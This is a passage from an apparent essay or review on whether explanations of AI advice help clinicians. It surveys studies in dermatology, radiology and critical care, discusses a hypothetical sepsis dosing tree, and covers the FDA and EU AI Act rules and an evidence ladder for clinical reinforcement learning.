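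Experiments outside medicine have also found little benefit from explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), 300 people made predictions from census and criminal justice data. Adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not substantially improve people's accuracy.

### Two studies of melanoma

Two dermatology studies from the same line of research made the right comparison, between an AI's diagnosis with an explanation and its diagnosis alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had found, such as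 grey patterns, and outlined them on the image.

The AI's diagnosis raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

The explanation had a clearer effect on the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by about 12%, and on their trust in the AI, which rose by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI more often, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase was not statistically significant (the interval ran from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points), so the study does not establish whether the explanation made clinicians easier to mislead.

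Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, later found a benefit from explanations. In their study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the help of an AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is on average less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 images.

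This result is weaker because everyone saw the explanations in the second session. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, which makes memory an unlikely cause, but the dermatologists could still have become more practised or paid more attention the second time. Giving half of them the explanations first would have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

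The 2025 study differed from the 2024 one in several ways that might explain its better result. The AI was more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each image. The system also showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier one showed every feature it detected. Together, the two studies suggest that these explanations add between zero and three points.

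### Right and wrong advice need separate measures

An explanation can raise overall accuracy while making clinicians worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose an AI's advice is right for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians who don't accept the advice are right 60% of the time. Clinicians accept 70% of the advice without an explanation and 80% with one, and in both cases they accept right and wrong advice at the same rate. The explanation then raises overall accuracy from 74% to 76%, but clinicians accept wrong advice for 16 patients instead of 14.

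| Correct decisions | 70% accepted | 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 patients with right advice | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| 20 patients with wrong advice | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| All 100 patients | 74.0 | 76.0 |

When the advice is wrong, clinicians can be right only if they reject it, and 60% of those who reject it are right. Clinicians reject wrong advice 30% of the time without the explanation and 20% of the time with it. For the 20 patients with wrong advice, that gives 20 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6 correct decisions without the explanation and 20 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.4 with it. Without AI, the same clinicians would get 12 right.

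Overall accuracy rises by two points, although the explanation has done nothing except persuade. If *p* is the accuracy of the advice, *q* the accuracy of clinicians who don't accept it, and *a* the share of advice they accept, then

overall accuracy = q + a(p − q)

Anything that makes clinicians accept more advice will therefore raise overall accuracy, as long as the advice is right more often than they are. In this example, clinicians who accepted everything would reach 80% accuracy and catch no errors.

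The explanation adds 3.2 correct decisions where the advice is right and removes 1.2 where the advice is wrong. The net effect on patients depends on how much harm each mistake causes. If losing a correct decision does more than 2.7 times as much harm as gaining one prevents, patients are worse off with the explanation.

Researchers should therefore report how often clinicians accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. An explanation clearly improves appropriate reliance if it raises one of these rates without lowering the other. If clinicians in the example accepted 80% of right advice and rejected 60% of wrong advice, they would make 73.6 + 4.8 = 78.4 correct decisions.

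These rates still count a clinician as accepting advice when he or she would have made the same decision without it. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed avoiding this by recording each person's decision before showing the advice. They then measure how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong initial decision, and how often they keep a correct initial decision when the advice is wrong. A dosing study should also score the final dose, because a doctor can reject a bad recommendation and still choose a bad dose.

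### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different type of output from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

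Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They were 7.2 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only a diagnosis, which is the fairer comparison.

Even this comparison did not use the same advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One more correct case in 20 could raise accuracy by up to five points, so better advice could explain much of the difference.

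Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways and got different results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.65 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the bare diagnosis. They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. The reported percentages suggest that only about eight cases remained, and radiologists got nearly all of them right, so this check had little chance of detecting a benefit.

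Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. For the list of five diagnoses, the table shows how often they agreed with the AI's first choice.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
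| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Physicians did this better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five, but not better than with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw almost no reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage over the bare diagnosis when the AI was right.

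Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the step-by-step reasoning behind it was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%). If they had relied on the reasoning, its flaws should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis. They may have checked the diagnosis against the scan instead, or found a detailed argument convincing without examining each step. Each figure comes from few cases, so the difference is only suggestive.

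### When the advice is wrong

Choosing an antidepressant is more like sepsis dosing than reading a scan is, because the doctor must pick a treatment and cannot tell from an image whether it will work. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians written descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions came with a machine-learning recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers scored each choice against the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

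The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily interpretable explanation, clinicians chose significantly worse than they did without AI. A short tree may therefore not protect doctors from bad advice. But this result does not prove that the explanation caused the worse choices, because the comparison was with no AI, not with the same wrong recommendation alone.

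Jabbour and colleagues isolated the effect of explanations in a 2023 randomised study. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge what had caused acute respiratory failure in patients described in short written cases. Some clinicians saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

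The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians regained only about two of the 11 points they had lost when they saw a heatmap that highlighted an irrelevant part of the X-ray, which could have alerted them to the bias. The interval for that improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmap might have helped a little, but it was far from enough to make the biased model safe.

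Other studies give little reason to expect explanations to solve this problem. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested safety, for instance by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that reported harm, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. Both studies that reported a benefit used designs meant to discourage automatic acceptance, such as showing contrasting explanations.

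Some experiments cannot detect this harm because of how the researchers chose the advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that annotations on the X-ray helped doctors who were not radiologists. But all of the advice was correct, so an explanation that only made doctors more likely to follow advice would have helped them just as much.

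*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 94 radiographers and students in which the AI misdiagnosed nine of the 21 sets of X-rays. All participants saw a heatmap first and the AI's diagnosis later. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, nor when students looked at X-rays with an abnormality. Because everyone followed the same order, the study cannot separate the heatmap's effect from that of earlier looks at the image.

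Clinicians may accept wrong advice even when they have doubts about it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each, with a wrong AI recommendation in 11 of them. Participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy on average, but still accepted half of them, and they rejected 16% of the right ones. The study did not compare explanations, but it suggests that an explanation could lower trust in bad advice without leading clinicians to reject it.

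Rejecting right advice also makes decisions worse. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises a crossover trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. The AI was right for 80% of the scans. Rejecting right advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, which is named after this result, appears to be an earlier report of the same trial. Right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, so there were more chances to reject it. In the worked example with 70% acceptance, rejecting right advice loses 9.6 correct decisions and accepting wrong advice loses 8.4.

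Yesil's summary reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct advice and an annotated scan as with no AI. The correct advice alone may have produced most of that gain, so the figure does not measure the value of an explanation, despite the summary's title.

The timing of an explanation may also matter. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. People relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment, and the article suggests having users commit to a first opinion. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped only if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis. These findings are compatible if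 early advice is more persuasive, because it would then help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

### When can an explanation help?

On one account, an explanation helps only if checking the advice takes the user less effort than making the decision without it. Finding the way through a maze may take several minutes, but a person can trace a suggested route in seconds and will notice if it runs into a wall. If checking the explanation takes as long as solving the maze, a careful person might as well solve it without help, and someone in a hurry will accept the route without checking it.

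*A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* reports that in experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanation was simpler than the task, or when they earned money for correct decisions. Explanations as complex as the task did not help.

The account explains several of the failures above. A heatmap shows where a model found something important but not what it found, so the doctor still has to read the X-ray. Chanda and colleagues (2024) add that a doctor who sees a genuine sign of disease in the highlighted area may wrongly assume that the model used it. In a breast cancer study covered by Ud Din and colleagues, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed, and longer explanations take more effort to check. The doctors in the intensive care simulation saw the same explanations with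 safe and unsafe doses, so checking the explanations could not have revealed an unsafe dose.

The melanoma explanations were easier to check because a dermatologist can see at once whether the outlined area contains a grey pattern. In the 2024 study, clinicians who were more involved in this kind of imaging gained slightly more from the explanations, as we would expect if they were checking the features. But the correlation was weak (0.2), and the 2025 study found no relationship between years of experience and gains from the explanations.

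The radiology trial is harder to reconcile with the account. The step-by-step arguments averaged 189 words and the bare diagnoses 63, so radiologists had more to check. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with either format, and flawed reasoning did not deter them from accepting a correct diagnosis. If the longer arguments improved accuracy, they may have done so by persuading radiologists to accept good advice.

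An explanation can be easy to check and still not show whether the advice is right. A dermatologist may confirm that a mole has every feature the AI named and still miss one that the AI overlooked. Ease of checking seems necessary for catching errors, but people also have to do the checking, and what they check has to be relevant to whether the advice is right.

### The AI's record on similar patients

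Instead of explaining its advice, a system could tell clinicians how often it has been right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, but not when told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The abstract does not identify the participants as clinicians, so the result needs to be confirmed with doctors and nurses.

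Participants made better decisions but did not report understanding the system better. A person can be careful with an AI's advice about a certain kind of patient without knowing why the AI makes mistakes with them.

Extending the worked example shows how much this could help. Suppose the advice is again right for 80 of 100 patients, but it is right for 66 of 70 patients in one group and only 14 of 30 in the other. A clinician who knows the AI's record in each group can accept all the advice in the larger group and decide alone in the smaller one. If the clinician is right 60% of the time alone, that gives 66 + 18 = 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 from accepting all the advice and 60 from deciding alone for every patient.

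However, the record has to be long enough to be reliable. With 14 right answers in 30 cases, the AI's true accuracy in the smaller group could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 65%. If it is above the clinician's 60%, the clinician should accept the advice after all.

A system can also show how certain it is about each prediction. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing this slightly improved accuracy on non-clinical tasks compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.049). In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians saw explanations and the AI's confidence, but their average trust was nearly the same when the AI was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96). Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell only slightly when the AI was uncertain, from 7.82 to 7.69.

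### From diagnoses to a sepsis tree

A distilled tree's rules are the actual basis of its recommendation. In contrast, a language model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and readers have to guess how to interpret a heatmap.

Like a distilled tree, the 2024 melanoma system made its diagnosis with a rule that anyone could apply. A neural network looked for features on a list, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever the network found at least two that indicated it. The explanation did not significantly improve accuracy. For the 2025 study, the researchers trained the network to predict the diagnosis and the features separately, so the features shown no longer determined the diagnosis, and accuracy improved. Too much else changed between the studies to conclude that faithful explanations are worse, but the results don't support the idea that an explanation will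 improve decisions just because it is the real basis of the advice.

A doctor can check for only some types of error at the bedside. Suppose the hypothetical sepsis tree recommends raising the vasopressor and giving a little more fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and a high lactate who has already had the initial fluid. The doctor can quickly check whether the blood pressure reading is accurate, whether the fluid total includes what the ambulance crew gave, and whether the lactate result is recent. The doctor couldn't see any of these possible errors from an unexplained dose, and checking for them takes far less time than working out a dose from scratch.

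The path gives no reason for the lactate threshold, so a doctor who doubts it has to make the decision from scratch. A readable path should therefore help clinicians catch wrong inputs and patients outside the tree's scope, but it is unlikely to help them catch a wrong rule that seems plausible.

Showing a doctor a path of three conditions through a decision tree might make a bad rule more convincing, because the doctor can confirm that all three are true, although none of them shows that the recommended dose is good. Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong antidepressant recommendations did harm specifically when the explanations were brief and easy to interpret, as such a path would be.

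Leaves that offer several treatments carry another risk. In the radiology trial, doctors who saw a list of five diagnoses followed the AI's first choice when it was wrong far more often than the other groups did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from considering other options. A leaf with three acceptable doses might make a clinician less likely to think of a fourth. The comparison between groups is imperfect because the AI's first choice was right in 65% of cases in the list format, compared with 75% when it gave a diagnosis alone.

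Case-specific reliability seems a natural addition to a tree, since each leaf already groups similar patients. For a diagnosis, the screen could show how often the advice in that leaf had been right. For sepsis, nobody knows which past doses were right, so the screen could instead show how many past patients the leaf contains, how often the tree matches its teacher there, and how often clinicians gave the recommended dose. These figures would show a clinician when a leaf has little data behind it, but the clinician might mistake frequent past use of a dose for evidence that it works.

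The user test proposed earlier compares a tree with a teacher's recommendation and an explanation. It also needs a group of clinicians who see the tree's dose without the readable path, to isolate the path's effect. The researchers should plant a wrong input in some cases, such as a fluid total that omits an uncharted bag, and an unsafe threshold in others where the inputs are correct. If the path helps by letting clinicians check the inputs, those who see it should reject more of the doses based on wrong inputs. They may not reject more of the doses based on unsafe thresholds, and they will reject fewer if the path persuades them that the dose is right.

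## Must clinicians understand a policy before relying on it?

Explanations have done little to help clinicians catch bad advice, so perhaps clinicians need a well-tested policy, whether or not anyone can understand it. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. The opposing view is that a doctor who cannot understand the reasons for a recommendation cannot spot its mistakes, answer for it or discuss it honestly with a patient.

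### Why a good trial might be enough

Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified the use of both drugs. By the same reasoning, if a dosing policy saved lives in a good trial, doctors should accept it even if they could not understand it.

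Plausible explanations also have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers hoped high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial those who took them had more cancer and a higher death rate. A doctor who accepted a sepsis policy because its rules made physiological sense could be making the same mistake.

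Doctors' own judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who lowers a dose for a frail patient may be unable to say how much weight she gave to age, kidney function and the patient's appearance, and an equally qualified colleague might choose differently. If a readable program is less accurate than an unreadable one, insisting on the readable one could lead to more deaths.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, object to explanations of individual cases. Methods such as heatmaps only approximate what a model did, the approximation may not hold for the patient in question, and doctors still have to interpret the result. Ghassemi and colleagues think these methods can help developers find faults in a model as a whole. They would rely on thorough validation to protect individual patients, including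 validation at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

### Why a good trial might not be enough

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an attempt to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to send home might have discharged people who urgently needed treatment. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it there.

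Defenders of unreadable models reply, correctly, that the prediction was correct for patients receiving usual care and that the error would have been using it for a different decision. Reading the rule exposed this problem without putting anyone at risk. A trial of that decision might also have exposed it, but patients could have died in the process. Sepsis policies can be confounded in the same way.

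A trial can also succeed without revealing that the policy harms a small group. Suppose a policy cuts mortality from 30% to 25% in 98% of patients but raises it from 30% to 60% in the other 2%, who have a rare heart condition. Overall mortality falls to 25.7%, so the trial succeeds. With 1,000 patients in each arm, about 20 per arm have the condition, and about 12 of them die under the policy instead of 6. Even if someone looked for that difference, it could be due to chance. A doctor who reads a decision tree with no question about the heart knows that it can't allow for the condition, but couldn't tell whether an unreadable policy did.

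Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a policy's advice depends on the numbers it receives, while a vial of norepinephrine contains the same drug in every hospital. If nurses start charting fluid differently, patients may get different treatment even though nobody has changed the policy. A policy that has stopped learning still gives the same advice for the same inputs, so researchers can test it like a written treatment protocol, but the result applies only to the kinds of patients and records that the trial included.

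Doctors also know a great deal about lithium apart from its mechanism. They know that its safe range is narrow, that the kidneys clear it, and that dehydration can push it to toxic levels, so they measure its concentration in the blood. For a sepsis policy, the equivalent would be knowing which measurements it uses, which patients it suits and how it tends to fail. A doctor can know all this without knowing why a lactate threshold of 4 works.

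A doctor who prescribes a dose may have to justify it to colleagues or a court. A good trial would justify using the policy in general, but it would not show that the policy was using the right fluid total for this patient. It seems unfair to blame a doctor for an error that the software gave them no way to see. If a hospital adopts an unreadable policy, the hospital and the developer should take more of the responsibility.

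**Informed consent.** A doctor proposing lithium explains its benefits, risks and alternatives, and can leave out the mechanism. Patients may want something similar for AI. In one study reviewed by Kuo and colleagues, 50 Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening if humans stayed involved and the AI performed well. Many patients with severe sepsis cannot discuss their treatment, so the doctor talks to relatives. They may not need to hear about lactate thresholds, but they might want to know what outcome the policy was designed to achieve. The AI Clinician was designed only to improve survival, so its advice may not suit a patient who would refuse months on life support. A doctor would not learn that goal from reading a tree distilled from the policy.

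Clinicians also can't judge a policy's effects just by understanding its rules. Doctors could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. They have no similar knowledge for judging a lactate threshold, so even a completely readable policy needs testing on patients. As with drugs, clinicians therefore don't need to know why a policy works, but they still need to know what information it uses and when to ignore it.

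### When the tree decides and when it only describes

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* distinguishes explainability that is built into an algorithm from explainability that other methods approximate. A distilled tree has built-in explainability if it makes the recommendation itself, but provides only an approximation if it describes a teacher policy that makes the recommendation.

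Ruth Silva's case can illustrate both arrangements, using invented numbers and the invented tree from earlier. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mm Hg, she has received 35 mL/kg of fluid, and her lactate is 3 mmol/L. Suppose the teacher relies mainly on recent fluid doses, like the network that Gross examined, and does not use lactate.

| What the record contains | Tree's recommendation | Teacher's recommendation |
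|---|---|---|
| The measurements above | Raise the vasopressor | Raise the vasopressor |
| A new lactate of 5 | Raise the vasopressor, add a little fluid | Raise the vasopressor |
| A corrected fluid total of 25 mL/kg, because a nurse had charted a bag twice | Give fluid, leave the vasopressor | Give fluid, leave the vasopressor |

If the tree sets the dose, the doctor can predict both changes from its rules. If the teacher sets the dose, the doctor sees that dose next to the tree's path. After the new lactate result, the path leads to extra fluid, but the teacher has not recommended any. The screen then shows either two conflicting recommendations or, if it leaves out the path's final step, a false reason for the dose.

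The first row is more misleading. The tree and the teacher recommend the same dose, so the case counts towards fidelity, but the tree's path includes a lactate reading that the teacher did not use. A doctor who doubts the reading might repeat the test before acting, although the result could not change the teacher's recommendation. A description can therefore have perfect fidelity on past patients and still give the wrong reasons for the teacher's recommendations.

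Even a small mismatch rate adds up over a stay in intensive care. If fidelity is 95% and mismatches are independent, a patient with 18 four-hour decisions has about a 60% chance of at least one decision where the path leads to a different dose from the teacher's. At 99.8% fidelity, the chance is about 4%. Real mismatches probably cluster in certain patients, so fewer patients would be affected, but some of those patients would get false reasons repeatedly.

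Software that uses a tree only to describe a policy should compare the tree's recommendation with the policy's every time and warn the doctor when they differ. The warning might also indicate that the patient is unusual, though that would need testing. Rudin's and Ghassemi and colleagues' objections to approximate explanations apply only to this arrangement, but Ghassemi and colleagues' demand for validation applies to both arrangements.

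If a trial showed that the teacher saved more lives than the tree, it might be better to use the teacher and admit that the short rules don't fully explain it. No trial has shown this for any sepsis teacher, so relying on the tree gives up no proven benefit.

### The American test

American law does not require clinicians to understand all the software they use. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, their ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, the agency that regulates devices, explains the test in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. Software for health professionals falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

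- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
- It supports the professional's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

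For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show the user when a patient's values are missing or unexpected. FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that professionals can review the recommendations.

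A short tree shows its inputs and logic, but these are only part of what FDA means by the basis. In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for depression identifies its inputs and is not for urgent use, but it fails the agency's test because users cannot see the full reports of the studies behind the list or which studies best match the patient. A sepsis tree without information about its training data and validation would probably fail for similar reasons. A complex model does not fail simply because it is complex. FDA accepts a summary of the general approach, including machine learning approaches, if the summary is detailed enough for the user.

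FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also points to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which increases when people have to act quickly. This bias can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

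Two of FDA's examples are close to sepsis dosing. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. FDA gives no example of a tree that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses, but its recommendation for a patient with a blood pressure of 58 mm Hg would almost certainly be time-critical. If the tree also analysed hourly readings from a monitor, it would probably fail the first criterion, since FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements as a pattern.

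FDA makes no exception for short rules. A developer could object that a three-question tree takes seconds to read, and that doctors can study it and its evidence before an emergency, as they do with a resuscitation protocol. This is an advantage over an explanation the software generates for each patient, but a doctor in a hurry may still not check whether the inputs are right.

In January 2026, FDA changed how its guidance treats urgency. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 6 January version removed most of the wording that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, and added urgency to the discussion of the fourth. FDA deleted a leftover reference in the current version, issued on 29 January, but several examples still mention urgency when explaining why software fails both criteria. FDA also said it would not enforce device requirements for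 software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Neither change is likely to help a sepsis tree, because several doses are often defensible and the decision is urgent.

Software that fails the test is a device under FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. American law therefore allows advice that clinicians cannot review themselves, with the regulator examining the evidence instead. This is close to the argument from drugs, except that FDA does not require a clinical trial for every device.

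### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that use AI and need an independent assessment before sale. European device law generally requires that assessment for software that informs treatment decisions, so a commercial sepsis policy would almost certainly be high-risk. A short tree would probably not be exempt just because it is simple. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules written only by people, but a distilled tree's rules come from machine learning, even if a committee later edits some of them.

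Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required inputs, and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require every clinician to be able to simulate the model.

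Article 14 covers human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate,

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A readable tree helps most with interpreting the output. Testing is needed to find the policy's limitations, and a doctor can override a dose only if the hospital gives them the time and authority to do so. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the American test, these duties do not depend on whether a decision is urgent, so the developer of a sepsis policy has to make oversight workable in an emergency.

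The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit assessment. A dosing device is not on that list just because it is a medical device, so Ruth Silva's family could not normally use this right to have her dose explained.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes compliance difficulties partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products such as medical devices. The duties will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 for the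 listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

The European Parliament and Council also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. The European Commission can limit particular requirements of the Act where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for a sepsis policy in 2028 may still change.

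## What evidence would justify using the policy on patients?

American and European rules cover what developers must disclose and how hospitals must supervise an AI system, but they don't specify which studies would show that a sepsis policy helps patients. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) arranges such studies in six stages, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The ladder is one researcher's proposal, based on a selective review of the literature, and no regulator requires it.

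The table applies Zhao's stages to a distilled sepsis tree. The results that should stop the project are suggestions, not Zhao's.

| Stage | What the developer measures | Result that should stop the project | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Whether clinicians accept the decision, inputs, time steps, goal and forbidden doses | Clinicians reject the goal, or don't make this decision at these intervals | Whether past records can support the policy |
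| Identification | How many past patients in each leaf received the recommended dose, and which confounders are missing | Almost no such patients in the leaves for severe shock | Whether the advice beats usual care |
| Estimation | Estimated outcomes under the tree, its teacher, usual care and simple rules | The tree's advantage disappears with another reasonable estimator | How patients would actually fare |
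| Stress testing | Results by severity, hospital and year, and under changed assumptions | A plausible change makes the tree worse than usual care | How clinicians will use the tree |
| Prospective study | Data failures, clinicians' doses and finally patient outcomes | Clinicians give unsafe doses on the tree's advice, or outcomes worsen | Whether a benefit will last or carry over to other hospitals |
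| Monitoring | Inputs, doses, overrides and outcomes over time | Doses or outcomes cross a limit set in advance | What would have happened without the tree |

### Before the tree runs on live patients

Developers can make serious mistakes before they train anything. Zhao points out that an action in the records may be a dose that was ordered, not one the patient received. Zhao also argues that developers should not represent forbidden treatments only as large negative rewards, because a gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. If giving extra fluid to a patient with fluid in the lungs carries a 50-point penalty, the policy will still recommend it whenever the expected gain is more than 50 points, and a tree distilled from that policy may do the same. A separate rule that blocks the dose avoids this.

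A policy's goal can also be wrong. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) criticises earlier sedation policies for relying on short-term signals such as blood pressure. The researchers trained policies to value both pain relief and survival, and these policies were associated with lower mortality in past records.

To check identification, the developer can count how many patients in each leaf received the recommended dose. If a leaf contains 400 snapshots from 60 patients, and only three of those patients received that dose, the tree should not make a recommendation there. Zhao recommends testing on later years and other hospitals, because a random split of patients hides changes in clinical practice.

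Off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's outcomes, though it has the weaknesses described earlier. In stress testing, the developer looks for conditions that make that estimate fail. Zhao concludes that if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the goal is badly specified, so the developer should not simply pick the version with the best score.

Developers can also test for specific hazards. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* lists a safety assessment in which Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and looked for them in past records. For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians had made, and for the fourth there was no significant difference. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage the hazards and trained a safer version. Zhao's argument implies that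 this version would still need a hard limit in addition to the changed reward.

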